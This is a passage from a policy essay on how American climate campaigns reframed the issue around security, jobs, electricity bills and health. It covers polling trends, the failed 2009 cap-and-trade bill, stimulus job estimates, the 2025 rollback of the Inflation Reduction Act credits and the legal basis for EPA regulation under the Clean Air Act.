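The experiment tested frames and messengers together. *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* (Jacobo, 2021) describes videos in which the general talked about national security, the scientist about her faith and the former congressman about his conservative values. Nobody saw an unknown speaker make the general's argument, or the general discuss a conventional climate topic such as polar bears. The comparison group saw no climate adverts from the campaign, so the result can't show that these videos did better than conventional ones would have.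 A press release in Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick* claims that the message and the messenger should both suit the audience. That is plausible, but this design couldn't test it.

The team also didn't measure how long the effects lasted. Goldberg told Jacobo that people engage only shallowly with online adverts, which makes it hard to change their minds for long. None of the reported gains was in policy support, and the researchers acknowledge that a change in beliefs doesn't always lead to a change in policy support.

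### Concern rose among Democrats

If reframing had won over many Republicans nationally, long-running polls should show it. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77 percent in January 2007 to 57 percent in the autumn of 2009, and was still 59 percent a year later. Between 2008 and 2009, the share fell by 14 points among Republicans and by 8 among Democrats. By October 2009 it was 35 percent among Republicans, down from 62 percent in 2007, according to a Pew news release.

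Concern later recovered. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that the share of Americans who worry "a great deal" about warming fell to 25 percent in 2011, then reached 45 percent in 2017 and 46 percent in 2020. It was 44 percent in March 2026. Almost all the growth came from Democrats and independents. Among Republicans, the share averaged 15 percent between 2009 and 2016 and 11 percent afterwards, and in 2026 it fell to 6 percent, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

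The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) cites polling in which the share of voters who were at least somewhat concerned about climate change had risen by 16 percent over a decade, and by 6 percent among Republicans. Some Republicans may have become a little more concerned even as fewer were very worried. Their view of the cause has hardly changed. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports that in 2016, 20 percent of Republicans thought warming was mostly due to human activity, compared with 21 percent in 2026.

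Republican opinion differs more between age groups than it has changed over a decade. In the same 2026 survey, 48 percent of Republicans under 30 said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

### Priority barely moved

A person can worry about climate change and still want the government to deal with other things first. Campaigners need people to treat climate change as a priority as well as worry about it, because legislators have limited time and make enemies when they pass a climate law.

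In January 2010, 28 percent of Americans said global warming should be a top priority for the president and Congress, down from 38 percent in 2007, according to Pew Research Center's *Global Warming Not So Hot* (2010). It ranked last on Pew's full list of 21 issues, which the economy and jobs led with more than 80 percent each. By January 2021 the figure was back at 38 percent, which ranked 15th of 19 issues, according to Axios (2021). In 2024, Republicans still ranked climate change last, according to Pew's *Republicans rank climate change at the bottom of their priorities* (2024).

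The Yale programme and the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication ask a less demanding question in their joint surveys, since an issue can be a high priority without being a top one. The share of registered voters who said global warming should be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress was 50 percent in *Politics & Global Warming, November 2016* (2016), 50 percent in *Politics & Global Warming, April 2022* (2022) and 49 percent in the politics edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

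Over the same ten years, the share of Americans who were very worried about global warming grew by nearly half, from about one in five in late 2016 (Diehm 2017, *Worries about global warming at highest level since November 2008*) to 29 percent by April 2026 (*Climate Change in the American Mind*, beliefs edition, 2026). The share of voters who wanted politicians to prioritise the issue stayed the same.

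The table compares the parties on both kinds of question. The 2020 figures come from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Politics & Global Warming* (2020). The 2026 priority figures are estimates, calculated from separate results for each party's more liberal and more conservative voters.

| Opinion | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
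| There is solid evidence of warming | 2008 | 83% | 49% | 34 |
| | 2009 | 75% | 35% | 40 |
| Worry a great deal | Average, 2009–2016 | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 |
| Warming is mostly due to human activity | 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 |
| | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Top priority for president and Congress | 2010 | 43% | 11% | 32 |
| High or very high priority | 2016 | 74% | 24% | 50 |
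| | 2020 | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| | 2026 | About 78% | About 19% | About 59 |

Even voters who call global warming important rarely rank it first. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2025) found that in November 2025, 35 percent of registered voters said global warming would be very important to their vote in the next congressional election, but only 1 percent chose it as their most important issue. In the December 2008 poll that Nisbet cited to argue for reframing, 1 percent named climate change or the environment as the top priority. The two polls asked different questions, but nothing suggests that many people now rank the issue first.

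Judging by the surveys, years of talk about green jobs don't seem to have changed the belief on which the jobs argument depends. In 2016, 51 percent of voters thought that moving from fossil fuels to clean energy would help the economy and create jobs, and 27 percent thought the opposite. When Leiserowitz and colleagues asked a similar question nine years later, the figures were 49 and 27 percent.

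Clean energy used to be a safer topic with conservatives. In 2020, 65 percent of Republicans said the country should give priority to renewable energy over fossil fuels, but by March 2026 only 28 percent did, according to Kennedy and Kikuchi. A campaigner who stopped mentioning the climate and talked only about wind and solar power would still have lost much of this audience.

More Americans have come to see global warming as a health issue than as a security issue. In April 2026, 61 percent regarded it as a health issue and 60 percent as an economic one, but only 32 percent as a national security one. Respondents were given a list, so these figures can't be compared directly with the older survey in which nobody mentioned a threat to people unprompted.

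### What the polls can't settle

These polls can't show whether the new arguments raised or lowered concern, because too much else changed at the same time. Concern collapsed between 2007 and 2009, starting just as campaigners were adopting the arguments, and recovered after 2011.

The financial crisis made jobs and the economy more urgent, which probably explains much of the fall in priority by 2010. A Democrat who wanted climate legislation became president in 2009. Weather also affected opinion. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans said they had just had an unusually warm winter. News coverage also varies. The share of Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57 percent in the early 2020s to 39 percent in 2026.

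Opponents were also campaigning, and had started earlier. Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010) cite research by McCright and Dunlap, which found that conservative think tanks successfully challenged the idea that warming was a significant problem during the fight over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty. Campaigners who reframed the issue were therefore partly reacting to low concern and organised resistance, so someone reading a poll can easily mistake the reframing for a cause of the low concern.

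The polls also don't record who heard which argument. They could miss a small benefit, since if a message moved everyone by 2 points, the change would fall within the usual 3-point margin of error. But they are evidence against large, lasting national effects. If most Republicans had seen adverts that raised worry by 13 points, and the effect had lasted, the polls should show it by now. Either campaigns reached too few people, or the effects were smaller than in the experiment or wore off.

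### Following party leaders

Few voters have time to study climate science, so they may take their position from politicians and commentators they trust. Political scientists call the signals these figures send elite cues, and partisan cues are one kind.

Cues can explain why the two parties' voters moved apart, which the economy and the weather can't easily do. In 2001, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that warming was mainly due to human pollution. By 2026 the figures were 90 and 28 percent. A recession might make everyone less interested in the climate, but it is hard to see why it would make Republicans less likely to accept that humans are the main cause of warming and Democrats more likely.

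Differences within the Republican Party support the same conclusion. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites an October 2013 survey in which 61 percent of Republicans outside the Tea Party, a conservative movement then challenging the party's leaders, saw solid evidence of warming. Among Tea Party Republicans, 25 percent did.

The polls alone can't show that leaders caused these differences. People who already doubted the science may have joined the Tea Party or become Republicans for that reason, and politicians also follow their voters. Better evidence of cause comes from experiments, such as the one in which a policy lost Republican support once people learned it was the Green New Deal.

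Accounts also disagree about which leaders matter. Most emphasise Republican politicians and their allies, but the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* points to liberal leaders. Its explanation fits the period since 2017, when Democrats' average level of strong worry rose by 20 points and Republicans' fell by only 4. It might also fit the earlier collapse, if Republicans were reacting against Al Gore and then Barack Obama. The two accounts could both be right, since voters can follow their own leaders and also react against the other side's.

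In seven Pew surveys between 2016 and 2026, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for climate change stayed between 19 and 24 percent. Grist's *Despite Trump, more Republicans grasp that climate change is our fault* suggests that Republican voters drift back towards the scientific consensus when their leaders stop talking about the climate. If so, the drift has been slight.

Such a wide gap doesn't seem inevitable. The United States is more polarised on climate change than most industrialised countries, according to e-mc2.gr's *US voters linking climate crisis to rising bills*. In Britain, for example, the Conservative opposition backed the Labour government's Climate Change Act in 2008, so Conservative voters had no signal from their leaders to oppose it. Britain differs from the United States in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that party leaders caused the difference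 in polarisation.

If leaders matter this much, a new argument may help more by giving a politician a reason to change position than by persuading voters one at a time. None of the four speakers in the adverts held elected office. Serving Republican leaders might have more influence, as the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues tentatively suggested, but they also have more to lose, because only 11 percent of conservative Republicans want global warming to be a high priority.

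## Laws promoted as job creation, from 2009 to the 2025 repeal

Between 2009 and 2022, Democrats in Congress promoted three large climate measures as ways to create jobs. A limit on emissions failed in the Senate. A stimulus law paid for clean energy, but economists can't say with any precision how many jobs that spending created. A package of tax credits became the country's largest climate law in 2022, but Republicans repealed much of it in 2025, with votes from members whose districts had gained factories.

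### A limit on emissions sold as a jobs bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, often called Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies need permits to cover what they emit and can trade them, so a company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits. The bill aimed to cut emissions from major sources to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 80 percent below it by 2050.

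Supporters of the American Clean Energy and Security Act talked more about jobs and foreign oil than about the climate. Closing the House debate on 26 June 2009, Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked members to remember four words for what the bill meant: "jobs, jobs, jobs, and jobs" (Nancy Pelosi's office, 2009). The House passed it by 219 votes to 212. Announcing the result in *American Clean Energy and Security Act Passes House* (2009), her office listed millions of new jobs first, less dependence on foreign oil second and the planet last. On a later page, *The Environment*, her office gave a combined figure of 1.7 million jobs for the bill and the stimulus law that Congress had passed in February 2009.

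Campaigners outside Congress used the same order. In *Naming the Problem*, a study of the bill's failure, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) describes Clean Energy Works, a campaign that began just after the House vote. It reportedly sent about 200 organisers to 28 states and spent about $50 million on advertising with the message "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security."

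The adverts rarely explained what the jobs were or how the bill would help a particular family. Skocpol suggests that the writers had few specifics to offer, because the bill consisted largely of deals among companies, unions, campaign groups and industries. In May 2009, only 24 percent of people told the polling firm Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. In the later experiment with climate packages, people responded to specific programmes such as a job guarantee, but in 2009 they mostly heard that the bill would create jobs, without being offered a programme of that kind.

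### Costs that people could picture

Opponents renamed the policy "cap and tax" and told families it would raise their spending on gas and electricity by up to $3,100 a year. Republicans had taken that figure from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, but one of the study's economists told them they had misread it. The government's estimates were far lower, though they were also open to dispute.

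| Yearly cost to an average household in 2020 | Who used the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $49–61 | Environmental Protection Agency | Net cost |
| $175 | Congressional Budget Office, then the bill's supporters | Net cost, after households get money back |
| $890 | Congressional Budget Office, then the bill's opponents | Gross cost, before households get money back |

The budget office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, gave the last two figures in the same report. When companies have to hold permits, they pass much of the cost on to customers. But the permits are valuable, and the government can return that value to households, for example by selling permits and paying rebates. The office estimated that in 2020 the gross cost would be $110 billion and the net cost $22 billion, so households would get back about 80 percent.

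Supporters used the smaller figure. Ed Markey's office compared the cost to a postage stamp a day and said low-income families would end up $40 better off. C2ES (2009), a policy organisation then called the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, used the two government estimates to argue that the impact on households would be fairly small. It belonged to the coalition that had designed much of the bill, so it was not neutral.

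The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, replied in *Enron Accounting* (2009) that the real figure was $890, and that the Congressional Budget Office had reached $175 only by adding back government spending. The Heritage Foundation's *CBO Grossly Underestimates Cost of Cap and Trade* objected that the estimate left out lost economic output. The budget office estimated that loss separately, in Senate testimony. It said the system would make the economy a quarter to three-quarters of a percent smaller in 2020 than it would otherwise be, and 1 to 3.5 percent smaller in 2050, when it expected the economy to be about two and a half times as large as at the time of the testimony.

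The net figure is the better measure of how the policy would affect a household's finances. But people would see the price rise every month, while much of the money would return in ways few would notice. The estimate also covered only one year, and the Environmental Protection Agency expected costs to rise to between $123 and $174 by 2050 as the limit tightened. The Congressional Budget Office (2009) warned in its covering letter that the analysis didn't include the bill's potential benefits.

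By September 2009, seven studies of the bill's costs had appeared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change*. A voter who heard about several of them might reasonably have concluded that nobody knew the cost, which did not help the bill. The supporters' jobs figure was no more certain and was harder to picture. A family could compare $3,100 with its own expenses, but it could not tell from a national total of 1.7 million jobs whether anyone at home would get one.

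### Why the bill died in the Senate

The Senate never voted on the bill. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, gave up on it in July 2010, when no version had a chance of getting the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block legislation.

Skocpol blames the campaign's strategy, which centered on the US Climate Action Partnership. The heads of more than two dozen large companies negotiated a detailed plan there with leading environmental groups, assuming that business support would bring Republican votes. The companies could bargain inside the partnership while their trade associations lobbied against the result. The environmental groups had no such fallback, so they kept making concessions.

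She compares this with the campaign for health reform, which became law in March 2010. The coalition Health Care for America Now spent $47 million over about two years, much of it on linking unions and community groups in dozens of states, which then pressed their own members of Congress. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80–100 million a year but spent most of it on mass advertising. When Tea Party activists filled town-hall meetings in August 2009 to attack both bills, climate campaigners had few local groups ready to answer.

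The Tea Party also made compromise riskier for Republicans. Mike Castle, one of eight House Republicans who had voted for the bill, lost a Senate primary in 2010 to a Tea Party candidate. John McCain had sponsored cap-and-trade bills and supported the idea as the Republican presidential candidate in 2008. By 2010 he faced a primary challenge from the right, and he abandoned the effort. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agrees that the radicalisation of the conservative movement was the root cause, but adds that hardly anyone in Washington had foreseen it.

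Many environmentalists whom Skocpol interviewed blamed the recession instead. It did push climate change down the public's list of priorities, but the House passed the climate bill during the recession, and Congress passed an equally complicated health law before the economy had recovered. Other campaigners blamed President Obama for putting health reform first. Skocpol points out that the White House helped win the last House votes for the climate bill, and that health reformers made identical complaints about his leadership.

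The lack of Senate votes is a stronger rival explanation for the failure of cap and trade, and it weakens Skocpol's comparison with health reform. All 60 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for health reform in December 2009, but several Democrats from coal and oil states would never have voted for a cap on carbon. Health reformers completed their legislation through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate had voted in April 2009 against using that procedure for cap and trade. Local organising might have persuaded a few reluctant Democrats, but the bill also needed Republican votes, and Skocpol's account of the primaries suggests why organisers on the left would have struggled to win those.

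Lobbying may have mattered too. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimated how much the bill would have changed each listed company's value and compared this with the company's lobbying spending. Companies that expected to gain spent more in total, but each dollar spent by those that expected to lose had more effect.

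They calculate that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to EPIC's summary of the study. These percentages come from a model of how companies compete for influence, so they are less reliable than the spending records. In the model, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing even without any lobbying.

None of these explanations depends on the jobs argument, and there is no way to test what it contributed, but it didn't bring the Republican votes its users hoped for. Skocpol thinks supporters needed to offer families something more concrete than future jobs for some people, and suggests paying most of the permit revenue to every citizen as an annual dividend. A Senate bill along those lines would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. A dividend makes the returned money as visible as the higher prices,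 but that may not be enough. Canada sent households regular rebates from its carbon charge on fuels, and still scrapped the charge in 2025 after years of attacks on it as a tax.

### Counting the jobs from the stimulus

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of February 2009 paid for renewable energy, more efficient buildings and other green projects as part of a much larger effort to end the recession. Because it relied on spending, it avoided the problem of raising energy prices.

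In *The Employment Impact of a Green Fiscal Push*, Popp, Vona and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how many jobs green spending created. They compared 587 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, that had received different amounts per person. Each extra $1 million was associated with about 15 more jobs a year between 2009 and 2012, and about 25 between 2013 and 2016.

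The spending's effect on jobs is hard to measure because areas with more technical expertise won more of the money and also withstood the recession better. Those areas already had a similar employment advantage in 2000–2003, years before the law passed. Once the researchers subtracted that advantage, they could no longer distinguish the effect on total employment from zero. They therefore gave a long-term range of zero to 25 jobs per $1 million.

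Earlier versions of the same research sounded more definite. The table compares them with the promise from the Speaker's office. The totals for the first and final versions are calculated by applying the estimated jobs to the $62 billion of green spending given in Brookings' *The employment impact of a green fiscal push*.

| Claim or estimate | Jobs per $1 million | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Promise for the stimulus and the 2009 climate bill together | Not given | 1.7 million |
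| Working paper, 2020 | 15 | About 930,000 |
| Conference draft, 2021 | Slightly more than 10 | 640,000 |
| Final version, 2021 | 0 to 25 | 0 to about 1.55 million |

The promise covered a climate bill that never passed, so the stimulus alone couldn't have fulfilled it. The final paper's range is so wide that supporters and critics could both cite it honestly. Anyone who quotes only the 640,000 figure is using a draft that the researchers later made more cautious.

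The timing was also bad for politicians. *The Employment Impact of Green Fiscal Push*, a working paper by Popp, Marin and colleagues, found little evidence of significant short-run job gains, and the clearest growth came after 2012. The Democrats had already lost the House in November 2010. A law that builds an industry over a decade may be good climate policy but do little for voters who need work this year.

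The results are more reliable for particular kinds of work, because places that received more money hadn't already been gaining those jobs faster than others. Most of the new jobs were manual, many in construction, and they lasted. This matches what campaigners had promised workers without degrees, except that manual wages didn't rise. Areas in the top quarter for relevant technical skills gained 40 to 70 percent more jobs than the typical area, before any adjustment for earlier trends. Green spending may therefore do least for places that lack those skills, including some that stand to lose most when coal and oil decline.

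Employment in American coal mining fell from just over 100,000 in 2011 to about 49,000 in 2020. Employment in renewable power generation doubled over the decade, but only to about 10,000. That figure understates the jobs the industry supports because it leaves out people who build wind and solar farms or make the equipment. But it shows why a miner might doubt that a finished solar farm would replace the jobs at a mine.

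### One bankrupt factory

In September 2011 Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels, went bankrupt and laid off about 1,100 people. The government had guaranteed a $535 million loan to the company under the stimulus, and Obama had visited its factory in 2010 and praised it as an example of the clean energy economy. Republicans investigated the loan and used Solyndra's name throughout the 2012 election campaign as shorthand for wasted money and political favouritism.

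Solyndra's failure was not typical of the programme that funded it. Cheap Chinese panels had undercut the company's unusual design, but most companies with similar loans survived. In 2014 the Department of Energy reported that interest payments had more than covered the programme's losses. By then the Solyndra story had been circulating for three years, and a report on loan repayments was unlikely to attract as much attention as the federal raid on the bankrupt company's factory.

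Job training gave critics better evidence. The stimulus set aside $500 million to train people for green jobs. In September 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that grant recipients had placed only about a tenth as many people in work as they had planned. Much of the money was still unspent then, but a second audit a year later still found the programme far below its targets, especially the target for people keeping a job for six months. Training is of limited use when employers aren't yet hiring, and green employment grew mostly after the audits.

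Opponents can check a promise of jobs more easily than a claim about how much warming a law will prevent by 2050. A reporter can visit a closed factory or ask how many trainees found work. Campaigners who promote a law as job creation therefore need programmes that produce visible results early, or should at least avoid promising dates and totals they can't control.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its rollback

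By 2022, Democrats had designed the policy itself around jobs. The Inflation Reduction Act offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make equipment for them. Power projects above a certain size earned five times as much credit if they paid set wages and hired apprentices. Projects also earned more for using American materials or for building in areas that had depended on fossil fuels. Democrats named the law after inflation, rather than jobs or the climate, because inflation was by then the public's main economic worry.

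No Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, but its supporters expected the investment it brought to protect it from repeal. Companies announced most of their new factories in districts with Republican representatives, where land was often cheap and manufacturing already established. Supporters were confident that a member whose voters worked in a new battery plant would hesitate to back a repeal that could close it.

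Some House Republicans did hesitate for a while. In August 2024, 18 of them asked the Speaker to spare some of the credits, and in March 2025, 21 made a similar request. That July, Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large Republican package of tax and spending cuts. Only two House Republicans voted against the final version, so at least 19 of the 21 must have voted for it.

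| What the credit paid for | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Buying electric cars | Ended it after September 2025 |
| Home insulation, heat pumps and rooftop solar panels that households buy | Ended it after December 2025 |
| Wind and solar farms | Kept it only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or operate by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear and geothermal power, and batteries for the grid | Kept it into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement |
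| Manufacturing clean energy equipment | Kept most of it, but ended support for wind parts after 2027 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide | Kept it |

Local investment seems to have won only limited concessions. The manufacturing credit survived better than the credits for consumers, as one would expect if members of Congress were defending factories. Republican senators from Alaska and from Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, helped soften the deadlines for wind and solar farms. But wind parts lost their credit even though they are also made in factories, while carbon capture, which employed few people, kept its credit. Republicans' existing preferences for certain technologies seem to have mattered at least as much as where the jobs were.

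Members also never voted on the credits alone. The same bill extended Trump's tax cuts, which nearly all of them wanted, and the president was pressing them to pass it. Bundling policies can attract support for a climate measure, but it can also let a later majority repeal that measure as part of a larger package. The credits were especially vulnerable because ending them freed up money for tax cuts.

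The vote doesn't show that the factories failed to sway voters, because some were still being built or had only been announced, and residents had seen few of the promised jobs. Researchers studying whether projects changed opinions or votes also face the same problem as Popp and colleagues, which is that companies choose where to build. A growing suburb in Georgia differs from a shrinking coal town in ways that affect both its chance of getting a battery plant and how it votes. A fair comparison would need similar places that narrowly missed getting a plant.

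Even if a plant changed many minds, the district's representative might still fear a primary challenge more than a factory closure. A Republican in a safe seat who breaks with the president has to face primary voters across the whole district, and only a small fraction of them work at the plant. Republicans who had supported a carbon cap learned this in the 2010 primaries, and it seems to have applied to subsidies as well.

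### Subsidies instead of carbon prices

Across the three laws, policy shifted from limiting emissions to paying for clean energy. The order of events suggests that the jobs argument influenced this shift less than it might seem, even though it suits a factory subsidy much better than a carbon price.

Carbon prices faced strong opposition before Pelosi's speech. Senators had rejected cap-and-trade bills by 55 votes to 43 in 2003 and 60 to 38 in 2005, and a third attempt fell well short of the 60 votes it needed in 2008. During the 2008 primaries, Mitt Romney denounced the idea as a large tax increase. Supporters promoted a carbon price in 2009 by arguing that it would create jobs, but the effort failed. When economists and some conservatives revived the idea of a carbon tax in 2012, Republican leaders in Congress rejected it outright.

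After that defeat, subsidies looked like the policy that could still pass. Skocpol notes that in October 2010 the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Brookings Institution jointly proposed spending $25 billion a year on clean energy innovation. Some environmentalists had always preferred subsidies, and the Apollo Alliance's members had been unwilling to go further in 2003.

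The jobs argument had a clearer effect on the law's details. Markey had promised jobs that "can't be shipped overseas". To that end, the 2022 law rewarded the use of American materials and restricted the electric-car credit to vehicles assembled in North America. Such rules address the doubts of people who expect the jobs to go abroad, like the British voters in Lockwood's survey. But they also raise the cost of equipment and slow its spread when cheaper imports are available, so a campaigner who cared only about emissions would have little reason to ask for them.

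Economic models give the jobs argument some support, but the result depends heavily on how the government funds the subsidies. *Labor Reallocation, Green Subsidies, and Unemployment* (Fredriksson, 2026) compares a subsidy for green companies with a carbon price, each set to cut emissions by 7 percent, an estimate of what the 2022 credits would achieve. The subsidy leads to more employment because it makes hiring a green worker more profitable without discouraging other companies from recruiting. But this is true only if the government funds the subsidy with a tax that doesn't affect decisions about work, such as an equal charge on everyone. If it uses payroll taxes, the job gains disappear and the carbon price leaves people better off.

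In the same model, subsidies become a less efficient way to cut emissions as the target gets more ambitious. They make clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive, so people have less reason to cut their energy use. Fredriksson also finds in American survey data that workers in fossil fuel jobs rarely move into green ones. New green jobs could therefore raise total employment and still leave many coal and oil workers behind unless the government helps them move.

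So the change narrowed policy, but the alternative in 2022 was probably no law at all. Democrats had 50 senators. One of them, Joe Manchin, represented the coal state of West Virginia and had shot a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advert, but he voted for the tax credits. The act also included a small price on pollution, a charge on excess methane from oil and gas operations. The 2025 law postponed that charge until 2034.

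### Electricity bills and the word "climate"

American electricity prices rose faster than inflation in 2025, and many Democrats and climate groups started to defend clean energy by talking about household bills instead of jobs. They said that wind and solar farms are often the cheapest and quickest power stations to build, so cancelling support for them would raise electricity prices. In November 2025 Mikie Sherrill won the race for governor of New Jersey after promising to freeze electricity rates, and Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's power companies. Neither result shows that the argument helped clean energy, since voters may have been angry about their bills and punished whoever was in charge.

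The claim that clean energy lowers monthly bills answers the opponents' strongest argument, that climate policy raises household costs. Higher household costs seriously damaged support in 2009 and again in the experiment with climate packages. Campaigners who can say that bills will fall no longer have to offset that damage with a promise of jobs. But people can check their bills even more easily than they can check job creation, and bills also depend on gas prices, the cost of power lines and demand from data centres, which wind farms do not determine.

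The new argument revived an old dispute about whether to mention the climate at all. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank founded in 2025 to advise Democrats, urged them to stop saying "climate change" and talk about affordability. It argued that voters in competitive states see climate change as a problem but rank it far below the cost of living, and that the phrase makes a speaker sound partisan. The Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse attacked such advisers as "climate hushers". He argued that voters care less about the issue partly because Democrats have stopped talking about it, and that their silence lets fossil fuel companies escape blame for rising insurance costs and other damage.

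After the defeat of 2010, consultants had given environmentalists much the same advice: talk about green jobs, public health and foreign oil, and avoid mentioning global warming. One prominent environmental leader complained to Skocpol, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it." Skocpol recommends both explaining the danger openly and proposing a policy that visibly helps ordinary families.

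In the experiment on Republicans, leaving out climate change increased support for adaptation but not for emission cuts. A candidate who needs a few conservative votes next month may still have a reason not to mention climate change, but Whitehouse worries about the effect of years of silence.

The choice also affects which policies a campaign can defend. A campaign that supports wind power only because it is cheap has no reason to prefer it to gas when gas is cheaper. That happened after 2008, when shale drilling lowered the price of gas and power companies burned less coal. American emissions fell as a result, but Skocpol warned in 2013 that without a limit on carbon, cheap gas could also hold back wind and solar.

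## Health as the legal ground for climate regulation

After the Senate gave up on limiting emissions in July 2010, the federal government could still set limits under the Clean Air Act, an older law that requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate new-vehicle pollution that endangers public health or welfare. Health was therefore a legal argument as well as a message. Experiments suggest that messages about asthma have a modest effect on people's views at best, but if officials and judges accept the legal argument, the government has to act whether or not voters care.

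### From a finding to a duty

Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act, quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), states that the head of the EPA "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for certain pollutants from new motor vehicles. The EPA must first find that a type of air pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" and that vehicles contribute to it. Once it has made both findings, it must set standards, but it has wide discretion over how strict they are.

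Lawyers were using the health argument well before most campaigners adopted it. In October 1999, 19 organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts, 11 other states and several of the petitioners challenged the refusal in court. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The court didn't decide whether they were dangerous, but it held that the EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons based on the act. Massachusetts was able to sue because rising seas threatened its coastal land, not because of harm to health.

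The EPA answered in December 2009 with the endangerment finding. The agency concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger health because warming makes heat waves deadlier, increases ozone pollution, helps some diseases spread and worsens extreme weather. It also found a danger to welfare, including crops, water supplies and coasts. Vehicles produced about 23 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and about 4 percent of the world's, and the agency judged this enough to count as contributing to the danger.

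The Clean Air Act's definition of welfare includes effects on climate, so the EPA could have regulated greenhouse gases without mentioning health. Its endangerment finding rested on both health and welfare, and the health evidence made it stronger.

The agency issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011. Congress never voted for these standards. It had funded climate research since the 1970s but had not told any agency to limit greenhouse gases. Opponents in Congress introduced resolutions to overturn the finding, but the resolutions failed.

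### The Clean Power Plan

In 2015 the EPA used a different section of the act to issue the Clean Power Plan, which set carbon dioxide goals for existing power plants. The EPA projected that the plan would cut the power sector's emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. States could meet their goals partly by replacing coal power with gas, wind and solar. The journalist Megan Darby wrote that Obama had marketed the plan as a boon to public health.

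The Clean Power Plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 while opponents challenged it, and the first Trump administration replaced it with a weaker rule. In June 2022 the court ruled six to three, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, that Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to make the power industry shift away from coal. The court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance.

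The 2022 ruling limited how the EPA could regulate power plants, but left the 2007 decision in place. Justice Elena Kagan noted in her dissent that the industry had already met the Clean Power Plan's target through market forces alone.

### The plan's benefits, with and without cleaner air

Burning less coal cuts emissions of carbon dioxide, as well as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form fine particles and ozone that damage people's lungs and hearts. The EPA counted the resulting health gains as a co-benefit of the plan.

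The table gives its estimates for 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan* provides the totals and costs, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cost of EPA’s Climate Plan?* provides the climate figure. The health row and the final result without health gains were calculated by subtraction.

| Estimate for 2030 (billions of dollars) | Counting cleaner air | Leaving it out |
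|---|---|---|
| Climate benefits | 20 | 20 |
| Health gains from cutting other pollutants | 11 to 34 | Not counted |
| Total benefits | 31 to 54 | 20 |
| Cost of complying | 5.1 to 8.4 | 5.1 to 8.4 |
| Benefits minus costs | 25 to 45 | About 12 to 15 |

Cleaner air accounted for about a third to nearly two-thirds of the plan's benefits, but on these figures the other benefits alone justified its cost.

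That conclusion depends on the $20 billion, which includes damage avoided in other countries. *Missing Benefits, Hidden Costs* (Lesser, 2016), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, argued that the EPA had greatly overestimated the plan's direct benefits. If Americans received, say, a quarter of the global climate benefit, their share would be $5 billion, just below the lowest estimate of the cost. Anyone who counted only benefits to Americans would then need the health gains to justify the plan.

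When the EPA proposed to repeal the plan in 2017, its main analysis counted only domestic benefits. Some versions also gave less weight to future climate damage, or assumed that particles do no harm below a certain concentration. The estimated effect of repeal in 2030 ranged from a net loss of $28.3 billion to a net gain of $14 billion. By changing these assumptions, the agency could make the same rule look good or bad without disputing that warming was dangerous.

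### Whether a carbon rule should get credit for cleaner air

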